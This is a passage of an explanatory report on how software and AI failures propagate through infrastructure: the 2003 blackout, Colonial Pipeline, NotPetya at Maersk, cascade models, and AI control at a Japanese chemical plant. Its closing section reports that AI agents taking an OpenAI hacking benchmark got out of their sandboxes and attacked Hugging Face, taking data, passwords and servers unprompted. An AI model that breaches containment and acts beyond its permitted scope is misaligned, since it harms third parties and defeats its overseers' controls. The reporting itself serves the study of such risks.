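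Physical delivery is a safeguard because it normally forces the futures price back to the value of the commodity at expiry. In April 2020, however, it trapped buyers who had nowhere to store the oil. Cash settlement spares buyers from taking delivery, but it doesn't protect them from a distorted price. A rival exchange's cash-settled WTI contract followed the New York settlement price below zero.

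AI agents trading for companies without storage would face the same deadline. If their owners all told them to leave the market on the last possible day, they would have to sell at the same time. Spreading out the sales helps, much as a random delay does for car chargers. In May 2020, the United States Oil Fund began moving to its next contract over ten days instead of four.

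## When operators lose their software: the 2003 blackout and the Colonial Pipeline shutdown

On the afternoon of 14 August 2003, about 50 million people in eight US states and Ontario lost power. One cause was an alarm program in Ohio that had stopped working without anyone noticing. The engineers who relied on it could not see that their grid was failing, although the program had sent no harmful commands and had not affected prices. Software failures stopped container ports in 2017 and a fuel pipeline in 2021 for a similar reason. The equipment was sound, but people needed the software to run it safely.

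### An afternoon without alarms

FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, ran the grid around Cleveland and Akron with an energy management system. This software gathers measurements from power stations and substations every few seconds and raises an alarm when a line disconnects or a reading passes its limit. Nobody can watch thousands of readings at once, so operators tend to assume the grid is fine unless they get an alarm.

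At about 2:14 p.m., the alarm program got stuck on one event, according to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004). New readings queued behind it until they overflowed the memory reserved for them. The rest of the system kept collecting accurate data and sending it to neighbouring companies. FirstEnergy's operators could have found the same data by searching their screens one by one, but no separate alarm existed to tell them the alarm program had failed, so they had no reason to search.

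FirstEnergy's backup server failed for the same reason as its main one. When the main server stopped at 2:41, the system automatically moved its programs, including the stuck alarm program, to the backup, which stopped 13 minutes later. The backup could protect against a broken computer but not a faulty program, which makes this a small example of a common-cause failure. Screens that normally refreshed within three seconds took up to 59 seconds, and the pens on some paper charts drew flat lines.

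Both server failures automatically paged FirstEnergy's IT staff, who restarted the main server by 3:08 and saw that its programs were running. The alarm program was still stuck, but the staff didn't tell the operators what had happened or ask them whether the alarms were working again. Meanwhile, Cleveland was losing the main lines that supplied it from the south.

| Time (p.m.) | Computers and control rooms | Power stations and lines |
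|---|---|---|
| 12:15 | The regional coordinator's monitoring program starts to give unusable results | |
| 1:31 | | A 597-megawatt generating unit near Cleveland shuts down |
| 2:14 | FirstEnergy's alarm program stops | |
| 2:54 | The backup server fails | |
| 3:05 | | A line touches a tree and disconnects, at 44% of its rated load |
| 3:32 | | Another line touches a tree and disconnects, at 88% |
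| 3:41 | | A third line does the same, at 93% of its emergency rating |
| 3:42 | An operator tells IT staff that the screens are not updating | |
| 4:06 | | The overloaded Sammis–Star line disconnects and the cascade begins |

Other companies warned FirstEnergy that something was wrong. At 2:32, American Electric Power, a neighbouring utility, called to report that a line the two companies shared had briefly disconnected. FirstEnergy's operator had received no alarm and reported no problem. American Electric Power called again at 3:19, after a technician at the substation had confirmed the disconnection, and got the same answer. From 3:35, power stations and other control centres reported strange voltages, but FirstEnergy's operators thought the trouble was on someone else's system. At 3:42, one of them finally told the IT staff, "I think we've got something seriously sick." The operators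 and IT staff discussed a complete restart but decided against it because it would have left them with even less information while the grid was in danger.

The Midwest Independent System Operator, which coordinated reliability across the region, should have provided a second check, using a program that estimated the condition of the regional grid from available measurements. Around 1 p.m., an analyst fixed a data error in the program but forgot to set it to run automatically again. When a colleague noticed, the program still could not produce a result because nobody had entered a power line outage in another coordinator's area. The program returned to normal two minutes before the cascade.

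As each line failed, its power moved to the others. After the second loss, the load on the third line jumped from an estimated 82% to 120% of its normal rating. The loss of Sammis–Star cut the last main path into northern Ohio from the east. The Los Angeles Times' *Ohio Utility Faulted in Blackout* describes how the region then began to draw power counter-clockwise around Lake Erie. This overloaded more lines, and relays disconnected them, along with many generators, to prevent physical damage. By 4:12, the north-east had split into several electrical islands, and much of it was without power.

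Some areas of the United States waited four days for power, and parts of Ontario had rolling blackouts for more than a week. Estimates of the cost to the United States range from $4 billion to $10 billion. The highest estimate is a tenth of the $100 billion that counted as catastrophic in the expert survey by Saeri and colleagues. The relays probably kept the cost down, since operators can reconnect an undamaged generator much sooner than replace a burnt-out one.

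### How much of the blackout was the software's fault?

All three lines failed at loads below their emergency limits because FirstEnergy had let trees grow too tall beneath them. Working alarms would not have stopped the trees from touching the lines. The company cleared vegetation every five years, which was normal in the industry, and NERC had no rule on clearing it.

The grid was also fragile before the first line failed. The task force concluded that the grid met the formal reliability standard at 3:05 p.m. but had very little margin, because FirstEnergy had not properly studied how much voltage support Cleveland needed. Two large local generating units were already out of service. One was at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant, which had shut down for unrelated reasons before a worm infected its computer network that January.

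The software failure delayed the operators' response. The task force thought that by 3:46, only cutting off at least 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron might have prevented the blackout, and that it might already have been too late. Alison Silverstein, one of the investigators, was more confident, telling the Los Angeles Times that such a cut would have kept the failure "a local Ohio problem". With working alarms, the operators would have known about the first lost line 41 minutes before 3:46. The rules gave them 30 minutes to make the grid secure again after such a loss.

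It is uncertain whether FirstEnergy's operators would have used the time well. They had little training for emergencies and could disconnect few customers by remote control. The company did not routinely calculate what would happen if another line failed, and it had no adequate automatic scheme to cut off customers when voltage fell in the Cleveland area. The relays that respond to low frequency could not help during that hour. The grid as a whole had enough generation, so the frequency stayed normal while the lines carrying power to Cleveland overloaded.

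The task force therefore blamed the company and its regulators more than the program. It listed four groups of causes: the company did not understand its system well enough, its operators did not know the system's condition, trees had not been cut back, and the regional coordinators gave too little support. NERC found seven violations of its standards but had no power to enforce those standards, and the task force's first recommendation was to make them mandatory, with penalties.

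NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004) also held the operators partly responsible for failing to notice that no new alarms had arrived for more than 90 minutes. The criticism is fair, but it is hard to notice missing alarms while busy with other things. A watchdog detects this kind of failure more reliably. The monitoring program sends a signal every minute, and a separate device sounds an alarm if the signal doesn't arrive.

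The alarm program was ordinary software in one company's control room, so the blackout is not evidence that interacting AI agents would produce such a fault. It does show how much a failure can matter when operators don't notice it. If an AI agent watched the grid and reported only problems, operators could not tell whether a silent agent had stopped or had nothing to report. A watchdog program that checked for a regular signal from the agent would detect a stopped agent, but not one that kept sending the signal while misreading the data. Operators would therefore also need some measurements that didn't pass through the agent.

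### Colonial Pipeline stops its own pumps

FirstEnergy's operators did not know their software had failed. Colonial Pipeline's staff found out quickly, and they stopped the pipeline themselves.

The Colonial Pipeline runs from refineries on the Gulf Coast to New York Harbor. It carries nearly half of the fuel used on the East Coast and can move more than 100 million gallons of petrol, diesel and other fuels a day. Just before 5 a.m. on 7 May 2021, an employee found a ransom note on a computer in the office network. A criminal group called DarkSide had attacked the company with ransomware, which encrypts a victim's data so that the attacker can demand payment for the key. The control centre's supervisor ordered a halt. Employees began shutting the pipeline down at about 5:55 and had stopped all 5,500 miles of it by 6:10.

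Joseph Blount, the chief executive, explained the shutdown to Congress a month later in *Testimony of Joseph Blount* (2021). When the company shut down the pipeline, nobody knew how the attackers had got in or how far they had gone, so it wanted to stop the malware from reaching the operational network that controls the pipeline, if it had not already. Executives were most afraid that hackers might take physical control of the equipment, according to Stars and Stripes (2021).

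Blount was defending his company, and his claim that the shutdown stopped the malware from spreading is hard to test, since nobody knows whether the malware would otherwise have reached the pumps. The reasoning is still sound, because a needless shutdown would halt deliveries for several days, while an attacker in control of a high-pressure fuel line might cause a spill or a fire. With no quick way to find out which network was clean, the supervisor had good reason to assume the worst.

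Restarting the pipeline took much longer than shutting it down. Workers ran some local lines by hand within hours. While the control system was down, employees took readings along the pipeline and reported them in person, and crews drove more than 29,000 miles to inspect it. The company began returning all its lines to service on the evening of 12 May, about five and a half days after the shutdown. At 100 million gallons a day, the pipeline lost roughly 550 million gallons of capacity, minus whatever the manually operated lines delivered. Blount had also paid a ransom of $4.4 million, most of which the Justice Department later recovered (Tucker and Fox, 2021, *Colonial Pipeline CEO will testify before the Senate on ransomware hack*).

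Fuel tanks along the route hold stocks for such interruptions and should have limited the effects, but drivers rushed to fill up. Business Insurance's *Cyber defenses compromised ahead of hack* describes a jump in petrol prices, panic buying and local shortages, and KTVZ, an Oregon television station, reported that many filling stations in the Southeast ran out.

To see how quickly panic buying can empty a station, suppose a typical car has a 15-gallon tank, half full, and uses 1.5 gallons a day (the figures are invented). If every driver fills up on the same day, each buys 7.5 gallons, or five days' normal use. A station with five days of stock is empty by evening, although the region has as much fuel as before, because the fuel is now in car tanks. The drivers herded without any software because they all reacted to the same news, just as the Belgian batteries all reacted to the same price.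 Their buying removed the stock that made the system loosely coupled.

Criminals carried out the attack, but a company could face the same decision if agents in its offices began to behave strangely. Suppose an agent that handles orders starts changing files unrelated to its work, and the company cannot tell whether it has also reached the control network. The company might stop the plant as a precaution, and the shutdown would cause the physical harm. A firebreak between the office and control networks prevents such a shutdown only if staff can quickly confirm that it held. They also need a way to keep the plant running while the office systems are down.

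### Ports without their computers

On 27 June 2017, malware called NotPetya disabled computers at Maersk, the world's largest container shipping company. It looked like ransomware but spread by itself from computer to computer. It had entered companies' networks through Ukrainian accounting software, according to IBTimes UK's *'NotPetya' cyberattack cost world's largest shipping operator Maersk $300m*. Maersk contained it the next day, partly by shutting down many of its own systems.

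The attack damaged information, and for a short time Maersk's shipping line could not accept electronic bookings on its own systems. *Petya Ransomware Cyber-Attack on Maersk* (Port Economics, Management and Policy) reports that the attack also affected 17 of the ports run by Maersk's subsidiary APM Terminals, causing shutdowns or severe delays at ports including Rotterdam, Los Angeles, Mobile and Nhava Sheva in India. Some terminals had to find extra storage for export containers because staff could not look up their destinations. APM Terminals had 76 ports at the time (Fortune, 2017), so more than three-quarters were unaffected.

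Maersk's chief executive, Søren Skou, told investors that the affected terminals could not move cargo for up to two days, but that the ships operated normally throughout. Maersk's Los Angeles terminal stayed closed longer, from 27 June to 1 July. The Los Angeles Times reported these details in *Cyberattack cost Maersk as much as $300 million and disrupted operations* (2017). A ship can continue to its next port without the booking system, and a few days at anchor do it no harm. A terminal can tolerate much less delay, because every container it unloads takes up space until someone knows which lorry or ship should collect it.

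Employees kept some cargo moving with WhatsApp, Twitter and Post-it notes, according to SupplyChainBrain's *Cyberattack Cost Maersk $300M and Disrupted Operations for Two Weeks* (2017). FreshPlaza's *Maersk experiences increasing turnover on growing container market* reports that the first important programs were running again after about a week. A news story reposted on cur.at says full recovery took ten days, while Skou said business was back to normal after two weeks. The two figures may measure different things, since a port still has a backlog to clear after its computers are working again.

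Maersk put its losses from NotPetya at $250–300 million (*World's biggest shipping company counts cost of cyberattack*, 2017), less than 4% of its $8 billion revenue in the following quarter. *Port Economics, Management and Policy* gives an estimate of about $10 billion for all NotPetya victims together, which matches the highest estimate of the 2003 blackout's cost to the United States.

NotPetya resembles a failure in an agent ecosystem more closely than the Ohio alarm failure does, because it spread automatically between companies that had little in common except a piece of software. But people designed NotPetya to spread and destroy data, while an accidental fault would have to do both by chance. Maersk's workarounds also depended on the mobile phone network and WhatsApp, which staff used to write to one another. NotPetya had not disrupted those services, but a long blackout might.

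### How failures pass between two networks

Failures can also pass from equipment to software and back. In Italy's blackout of September 2003, the loss of power disrupted telecommunications, which made the grid harder to manage.

Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues (2009), in *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks*, worked out how far such a failure can go. (The journal *Nature* published their results in 2010.) Their model has two networks, such as power stations and the computers that control them. Every station needs one particular computer, and that computer needs that station. A node, meaning a station or a computer, works only if its partner works and if it still has a connection, directly or through other nodes, to the largest group in its own network. A failure then develops in steps:

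1. Some power stations fail at random, and their computers stop.
2. The gaps break the power network into pieces. Stations outside the largest piece fail, and their computers stop too.
3. The computer network has a different layout, so it breaks in different places. Computers outside its largest piece fail, and their stations stop.
4. The power network breaks up further, and the process repeats until no more nodes fail or none are left.

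For networks with random connections, the result follows from a short equation. Let k be the average number of links per node, p the share of nodes that survive the initial failure, and S the share that still work at the end. In a single network,

S = p × (1 − exp(−k × S))

The part in brackets is the probability that at least one of a node's links leads to the main group. In a coupled pair, a node must have such a link in both networks, so the probability is squared:

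S = p × (1 − exp(−k × S))²

With four links per node, a single network keeps a main group of connected nodes until it has lost 75% of its nodes (p = 1/k, where p is the fraction of nodes remaining and k is the number of links per node). The coupled pair collapses when about 39% are lost (p = 2.4554/k).

The collapse is also much more abrupt than in a single network, whose main group shrinks gradually to nothing as it loses nodes. For the coupled pair, the equation gives S = 37% when the initial failure removes 38% of the nodes, and S = 0 when it removes 40%. An engineer who judged the danger by the damage so far would have almost no warning.

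The steps show why. After an initial loss of 40%, 60% of the nodes remain. The first break-up of the power network reduces this to 53%, the break-up of the computer network to 43%, and the next two rounds to 39% and 36%. For several more rounds, the losses are so small that the process seems to be dying out. Then they grow again, and after about 15 rounds nothing is left. (These figures assume very large networks. In smaller ones, chance blurs the threshold.)

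Buldyrev and colleagues also found that coupling two networks removes the protection that hubs, which are nodes with many links, usually provide. A single network with a few large hubs survives random failures well because most failures hit less important nodes. In a coupled pair, a major power station may depend on a poorly connected computer, and it fails when that computer is cut off. Coupled networks with large hubs therefore collapse after fewer failures than coupled networks with the same average number of links spread more evenly. If the model is right, strengthening each network separately could leave the pair more fragile than it looks.

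### When the control network prevents failures

In the model above, the computers can harm the power stations by failing, but they never help them. Korkali, an engineer at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, and his colleagues thought this assumption determined the result. *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependency* (Korkali, Veneman and colleagues, 2014) compared that model with others in which the communication network helps operators stop a cascade.

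The researchers used a model of the Polish grid, with 2,383 nodes and 2,886 links, and added a communication network with a similar layout. When a line failed, its power moved to other lines according to the laws of physics, and overloaded lines failed in turn. Where a grid node had a working connection to the control centre, the centre could detect the overloads and order quick cuts in generation or demand. The researchers disabled 5% of the nodes at random and varied the share of grid nodes with such a connection from none to all.

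They tried three versions. In the ideal one, the communication equipment has reliable batteries and keeps working when the power fails. In the "non-ideal" one, it can fail when customers nearby lose power. If half of the customers at a node lose power, for example, the communication equipment there has a 50% chance of failing. In the "vulnerable" one, a communication failure at a node also immediately disconnects the generators and customers there.

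Adding connections made the grid safer in the ideal and non-ideal versions and more dangerous in the vulnerable one. When the researchers ran Buldyrev and colleagues' model on the same grid, adding connections always made it more dangerous. The results differ because of two assumptions about whether the control network can stop a cascade and whether equipment stops when its control fails.

Modelling the physics makes a grid look more vulnerable in some respects. When modelled without a communication network, the Polish grid was more vulnerable in the physical model than in a simple model where failures spread only between neighbours. Power can overload a line hundreds of miles from the original fault, as it did around Lake Erie.

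The thresholds for random networks should not be applied to real grids either. The Polish grid has only about 2.4 links per node. Two fully interdependent random networks with so few links would have no main group of working nodes even before anything failed. Real grids work, partly because their control systems usually have backup batteries and their power lines do not disconnect whenever a computer stops.

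Another model supports an intermediate level of coupling. *Suppressing cascades of load in interdependent networks* (2011) considers networks that can pass excess load to one another, such as neighbouring power grids. It shows that a few connections between them reduce the largest cascades, because each network can absorb some of the other's excess. Too many connections make large cascades more frequent, because each network also receives more excess load from its neighbour. In Korkali and colleagues' models, however, the best choice was always full coupling or none.

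The Ohio blackout fits Korkali and colleagues' account better than Buldyrev and colleagues'. The lines did not disconnect when the alarms stopped at 2:14, and the grid remained secure for another 51 minutes. The operators had lost the means to notice a growing overload and respond to it, much like removing the helpful control network from Korkali and colleagues' model. But that model optimistically assumes that the control centre chooses the best response as soon as it receives the data. In Ohio, neighbouring companies had accurate data and telephoned repeatedly, yet nobody cut demand in time.

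Colonial's pipeline and Maersk's terminals behaved more like the vulnerable version. The pumps and cranes still worked, but they stopped when the computers did. Korkali and colleagues consider that version unrealistic for power grids, where engineers try hard to prevent such dependence, but companies that move fuel or freight may have had less reason to prevent it.

An AI agent could make a system more or less resilient. One that spots overloads and suggests which customers to disconnect would strengthen the helpful kind of coupling, provided the grid can run without the agent. But if the owner stops training people to do the same work by hand, the equipment could stop the next time the agent fails. Maersk's employees could sort containers with Post-it notes because they already knew how the port worked.

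## AI in direct control of plants and grids: the ENEOS chemical plant and what has followed

Since 2022, a program that learned its job by trial and error has operated two valves at a Japanese chemical plant without waiting for anyone's approval. Most AI in industry has much less authority than that. Owners can give a program four levels of authority over a machine, such as a heated tank:

1. Reading data. The program forecasts how much heat the tank will need or notices that a pump is wearing out, but proposes no action.
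2. Advising a person. It recommends raising the temperature to 85°C, and an operator decides whether to do so.
3. Changing set-points within fixed limits. It enters the new target itself, but the control system rejects anything outside, say, 75 to 90°C. An ordinary controller still moves the valve.
4. Commanding actuators directly. The program decides how far the steam valve opens.

More authority doesn't always mean more danger. A program that commands one valve may be able to ruin only one batch of chemicals, while one that changes set-points for a fleet of batteries can affect a power grid. A program meant only to advise can also gain more authority than its owner intended if busy operators accept whatever it recommends.

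### Two valves in Yokkaichi

The plant, in Yokkaichi, belongs to ENEOS Materials, which makes synthetic rubber. One of its distillation columns purifies butadiene, a raw material for the rubber, by heating a mixture until one substance evaporates and leaves the other behind. The two substances boil at similar temperatures, so small disturbances can spoil the product. The liquid in the column has to stay near a target level. The company also wants to use as much waste heat as possible to heat the column, because steam is expensive.

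Most industrial controllers use a method known as PID, for proportional, integral and derivative. They calculate the valve's position from the error e, the gap between the set-point and the measurement:

u = Kp × e + Ki × ∫e dt + Kd × de/dt

The three terms respond to the size of the error, its accumulated total and how fast it is changing. Engineers tune a constant for each term (Kp, Ki and Kd) to suit each machine. PID works well when one valve controls one measurement. But in this column, operators had to use two valves to balance the liquid level against the use of waste heat, and rain or snow could upset both. Engineers had also tried without success to use software that predicts how the process will respond. Operators therefore adjusted the valves by hand about every 15 minutes, according to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, a report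 on a conference talk by Yoshiro Sakura, a manager at ENEOS Materials.

The replacement came from Yokogawa, which supplied the plant's control system. Yokogawa and the Nara Institute of Science and Technology had developed a program that uses reinforcement learning. Such a program tries different actions, receives a score, called the reward, for each result, and gradually learns which actions earn the highest total. In Yokogawa (2023), the Nara researcher Takamitsu Matsubara calls the design of the reward the key to the method.

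A simple invented reward shows why:

reward = −(d² + w × s)

Here d is how far the liquid is from its target level, in per cent, s is the steam used, in tonnes an hour, and w is the weight the engineers give to saving steam. Suppose the program can hold the level exactly on target with 10 tonnes of steam, or let it drift by 2% and use 5 tonnes. If w is 1, the scores are −10 and −9, so the program learns to let the level drift. If w is 0.5, they are −5 and −6.5, so it learns to stay on target. A poorly chosen w could teach the program to consistently save steam in ways that make the product worse.

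Trial and error in a real column would have been dangerous, so the program learned on a simulator. Engineers then compared its decisions with live data from the plant and with past operating data, including how it would have responded to earlier problems. If they couldn't explain what it was doing, or it didn't clearly save energy, they trained it again. For the next six months, it only recommended valve positions, and operators typed in the ones they accepted.

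The program then controlled the valves itself for 35 days, from 17 January to 21 February 2022. Yokogawa (2022) reports that all the butadiene met the required standard and that operators had to do little more than watch. But in Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, one plant employee recalls that operators phoned several times to ask whether they could switch the program off, because it moved the valves in ways they had never thought of.

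ENEOS Materials adopted the program permanently in March 2023, after almost a year of further testing during which the outdoor temperature varied by about 40°C. According to the two companies, the program used 40% less steam than manual control to maintain the liquid level in this column.

Fixed rules limit what the program can do to the valves. The plant's alarms, interlocks and emergency shutdown equipment still work independently of it, and operators can switch it off and return to conventional control. Sakura told the conference that "the AI model was never the only safety barrier". The program keeps the liquid within 5% of its target level, and the staff hope to reduce that to 2%.

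All of these results come from the seller and its customer, and Yokogawa sponsored Control Global's coverage. ENEOS Materials pays for the steam, so it has good reason to measure the savings correctly, but no independent auditor has confirmed the figures. Yokogawa's accounts also seem to disagree about whether the model was replaced. Its 2023 announcement describes the same model continuing after a maintenance shutdown, while its later customer story describes a new version that started in April 2022, after such a shutdown. The difference matters because a model that must be changed whenever engineers modify the plant must also be retested each time.

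By 2026, Sakura could report more than four years of routine use without a problem caused by the model. That is a good record for a production tool, but it is too short to show much about rare failures. If failures happen at random, λ times a year on average, the probability of seeing none in T years is exp(−λ × T). A program that failed every 16 months on average would still have a 5% chance of running for four years without a failure (exp(−3)). Engineers would need far more experience, or other evidence, to show that a dangerous failure happens less than once a century, and the interlocks are there partly because nobody has that evidence.

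### Google's cooling systems

Google had already let a machine-learning program control equipment in its own data centres, where cooling uses a lot of electricity. In 2016, its AI subsidiary DeepMind announced that neural networks trained on sensor data had cut the energy used for cooling by up to 40%. At that stage, the program only made recommendations, which operators found laborious to carry out.

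In 2018, Google let the program act on its own. Every five minutes, it used readings from thousands of sensors to predict how different settings would affect energy use, then chose the combination with the lowest predicted use that met the safety limits. It rejected actions whose effects it couldn't predict confidently. The local control system then checked the instructions against the operators' limits before carrying them out. Operators could take over at any time, and ordinary control rules served as a backup. Energy savings rose from about 12% to about 30% over nine months.

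This was closer to changing set-points than to the direct valve control in Yokkaichi, because a conventional system checked and carried out each instruction. In 2022, researchers at Google and DeepMind, working with the equipment maker Trane, reported savings of about 9% and 13% from tests of the same approach at two facilities outside Google. These are well below the earlier figures, perhaps because savings depend on how well the old system worked. Former members of the DeepMind project founded a company, Phaidra, to sell similar controllers to data centres and factories.

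A cooling fault in one data centre mainly affects its owner. But if many sites used the same controller, a bad update could make their servers overheat and shut down together. The grid would then lose demand suddenly, as it did in Virginia, though probably over minutes instead of milliseconds because the sites would heat up at different speeds.

### Where AI has authority in 2025–2026

Direct control has spread slowly, and many of the most ambitious plans are still plans.

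| Deployment | AI's authority | Status |
|---|---|---|
| ENEOS Materials, Japan | Commands two valves | Routine operation |
| Aramco's Fadhili gas plant, Saudi Arabia | Controls one gas-treatment unit | Operating, with evaluation under way in October 2025 |
| Battery bidding software, Australia | Changes output within owners' limits, through market bids | Routine operation |
| New York utilities | Mostly reads data and advises, as far as they have disclosed | In use |
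| Aker BP's Yggdrasil oil and gas field, Norway | Will advise planners and operators | Production planned for 2027 |
| Genesis Mission grid projects, United States | Research tools for planning and operations | Early development |

The clearest successor to the Yokkaichi project is at Fadhili, where Yokogawa's technology controls a unit that removes acidic gases from natural gas. A liquid containing chemicals called amines absorbs these gases, and steam then heats the liquid so the plant can reuse it. Gas Processing News' *Aramco and Yokogawa commission multiple autonomous control AI agents* (2025) describes several coordinated agents that control the process "directly and autonomously". As in Yokkaichi, engineers trained the agents on a simulator and connected them to the plant's existing control system, with its safety functions. The engineers extended the agents' control in three phases.

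The companies reported early results of 10–15% less amine and steam use, about 5% less electricity use and far fewer manual adjustments, but they had not finished evaluating the system. It is unclear from the description whether the agents move valves or change set-points, so they may have less authority than the program in Yokkaichi.

The Yggdrasil project's three platforms, more than 150 kilometres off the Norwegian coast, will operate from a control room onshore, and two of them will normally have no crew. The AI tools that the companies are developing will detect anomalies, rank tasks and draft shift plans, but people will make the decisions. The project's publicity suggests something more advanced. Gerhard Koch, an executive at its supplier Siemens Energy, describes an eventual "one-button start-up" in POWER Magazine. Operating a platform remotely requires a reliable communications link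 but not AI, and people may need a helicopter to get there for repairs.

Siemens Energy sells software that monitors power plant equipment and helps owners decide when generating electricity will be profitable. Its inspection robots can find their own way around a plant, but they have no authority over the turbines. Some coal-fired power stations have used neural networks since the 1990s to adjust the air and fuel settings of their boilers within limits. The newer systems extend this practice to harder control problems, so they are less of a break with the past than the phrase "autonomous plant" implies.

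In grid control rooms, conventional software has for decades sent power stations new output targets every few seconds, too often for a person to approve each one. If a grid company used AI for this task instead, the AI would take over from a formula that engineers can check line by line, not from a person.

Utilities mostly describe less sensitive uses. Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector* reports that they use deep learning to forecast the weather and electricity demand and to manage vegetation near power lines, a task FirstEnergy neglected before the 2003 blackout. They also use it to manage flexible demand and to group many small generators and batteries together. Software for the last two uses can change what customers' equipment does, so AI may have more authority over thousands of home batteries than it has in the utility's own control room.

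In battery fleets, automatic decisions already control large amounts of electrical power. In Australia, bidding programs submit offers for the batteries, and the market operator turns accepted bids into output targets that the batteries follow. The programs are in effect changing set-points through an auction. Some may use conventional optimisation instead of learned models, but that makes little difference to how much control they have.

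### What regulators know

Regulators have little independent information about how utilities use AI. On 17 September 2026, New York's Public Service Commission ordered electricity, gas and water utilities to list every use of AI within 60 days. The order begins an inquiry, although Utility Dive's headline called it an audit. The utilities will write the lists themselves, and the commission will then judge whether their AI policies are adequate. Utilities must update their reports twice a year, according to WXXI News' *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI* (2026).

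The commission was concerned about false output from AI models, configuration errors, cyberattacks and utilities' growing dependence on AI. Con Edison, which serves New York City, told Utility Dive that it uses AI for customer service, inspections, mapping and early detection of equipment problems. None of these uses would give AI direct control of the grid, but the list is the company's own summary of its practice.

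New York's definition of an AI system covers predictions, recommendations and decisions, so a program that forecasts tomorrow's demand and one that opens a circuit breaker could appear on the same list. To judge the danger, the commission would need to know what each program can do without a person's approval and what would stop a wrong command.

In a Connecticut petition, the state's attorney general, William Tong, and its consumer counsel ask for details of each AI system that utilities use, including the level of human oversight and the outside suppliers involved. WSHU's *Tong calls for review of AI use by CT utility companies* (2026) reports that Tong's office knows utilities have used AI, but that the extent is not public. The small number of known cases of direct control may therefore partly reflect what companies choose to announce.

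### Agents for the grid under the Genesis Mission

The Genesis Mission is a US Department of Energy programme that uses AI to speed up scientific research. It had 297 first-year projects by October 2026, according to the department's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). Larson's *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (2026) reports that the programme is funding tools to manage grid operations, support operators in real time and speed up the studies that new power stations need before they can connect. One grid project, from the Electric Power Research Institute, is called "Scalable Agentic Grid Engine". Brookhaven National Laboratory leads another, worth $14 million, to build AI models of the grid that it expects will speed up planning and improve operations.

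These are research projects, not evidence that AI agents operate American power grids. The Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects* (2026) describes their purpose as developing and demonstrating ways of using AI in research. FedScoop's *Energy Department demos Genesis Mission platform* reported that the department had so far allocated $250 million to 278 teams, most of them small teams in the programme's first phase. That averages about $0.9 million a team, enough for a prototype but not for the years of testing that a control room would need.

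### What slows adoption, and what speeds it up

Koch argues that plants need repeatable output, and that slightly different answers each time may be acceptable from an AI model writing a report but not from one running a process plant. This is a bigger obstacle for large language models than for the program in Yokkaichi. A language model usually chooses each word partly at random, and even without that randomness, a small change in the wording of a request can change the answer. A trained controller that has stopped learning can give the same valve position whenever it receives the same readings. The Yokkaichi program's good record is therefore weak evidence that an agent based on a language model could safely do the same job.

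Mistakes are also expensive. Koch writes that one wrong step in starting or stopping an offshore field can mean a week of lost production. If a supplier's program made that mistake, the supplier and the field's owner might argue over whether the cause was the model, a faulty sensor or a limit the plant's engineers had set too loosely. The owner may also have legal duties it cannot pass on to the supplier. It therefore has good reason to leave the final decision to a person, even if the program usually makes better decisions.

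Chemical plants and power stations operate for decades, and major changes often have to wait for a scheduled shutdown. Safety equipment may need certification, which is difficult to get for a learned model whose behaviour engineers can't fully predict. The Yokkaichi project avoided much of this difficulty by leaving the existing safety equipment in place.

Each new site also needs a lot of work. The Yokkaichi project took 18 months, from August 2020 to February 2022, to automate two valves that ordinary software could not handle. Later projects can reuse the method and some of the software, but they still need a simulator that matches the new plant and operators who trust the result. ENEOS staff wanted to try the technology next in the process that turns butadiene into rubber, which they expected to be difficult. Sakura advises against replacing conventional controllers that already work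 well, which rules out most of the valves in a typical plant.

Adoption has been slower than many manufacturers expected. In a 2021 Yokogawa survey of 534 decision-makers at manufacturing companies, 42% expected AI that optimises plant processes to have a significant effect on industrial autonomy within three years. More than four years later, Yokogawa and Aramco still presented control of a single gas-treatment unit as a historic milestone.

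Staff shortages alone, however, make a program that can do operators' work attractive. ENEOS Materials and Koch both mention that experienced operators are retiring, and Koch adds that they are leaving faster than companies can pass on their knowledge. But relying on the program also weakens the fallback to manual control. If the program in Yokkaichi is switched off, someone must again adjust two valves every 15 minutes. After four years of automatic control, some of the operators on duty may never have done this for a full shift. Regular practice would preserve the skill, but the plant would lose some of the steam savings.

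Lower energy bills are another reason to adopt AI, and on power grids speed is a reason too. When decisions come too fast for people to approve each one, people can only set limits in advance. As grids become faster, their software will therefore gain more authority, even if nobody has judged it reliable enough.

### Do agents with different owners share equipment?

None of these cases involves agents from competing owners giving commands to the same machine. In Yokkaichi, one program controls two valves for one company. Fadhili has several agents, but the same supplier designed them to work together on one unit. Google developed and used its own cooling software. A software error at any of these sites could cause a serious local accident, but it has no evident way to spread to another company's agent.

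The sites can still share weaknesses. Yokkaichi and Fadhili use the same learning algorithm and the same Yokogawa control system. Their AI models learned from different simulators, so a flaw that one model learned would not automatically appear in the other, but a fault in the shared control software could affect both. At Yggdrasil, Siemens Energy is supplying the control and telecommunications systems for all three platforms. This simplifies remote operation, but one fault could affect the whole field.

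The Genesis Mission's research platform looks more like an agent ecosystem. FedScoop reports that the platform's users can build their own tools and connect them to others through open protocols. Because it mainly offers models, simulations and scientific data so far, a failure there would be more likely to spoil research than to damage a power station.

Home batteries are a more likely case of different owners' agents controlling one device. An electricity retailer's program might command a battery to discharge because the price is high, while the local network company's program commands it to charge because solar panels are pushing the street's voltage too high. Without a fixed order of priority, the battery could switch back and forth as each program corrects the other. A rule built into the battery could prevent this by giving priority to the network company's command and ignoring further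 changes for several minutes.

Programs on the larger grid already affect one another even when they have different owners and share no device. The Australian bidding programs, for example, do so through the auction they all bid in.

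## AI agents that reached outside systems: the Hugging Face attack of July 2026

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents taking a test at OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had told them to attack another company, and OpenAI had tried to keep them from contacting one another. The agents got hold of data, passwords and servers, but no machinery. The case shows that a serious failure can start among AI agents without anyone planning it.

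### How the agents found one another

The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks that measure how well an AI model can break into software. An agent proves it has succeeded by retrieving a piece of data called a flag. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer that was supposed to have no internet access. Some tasks were accidentally impossible.

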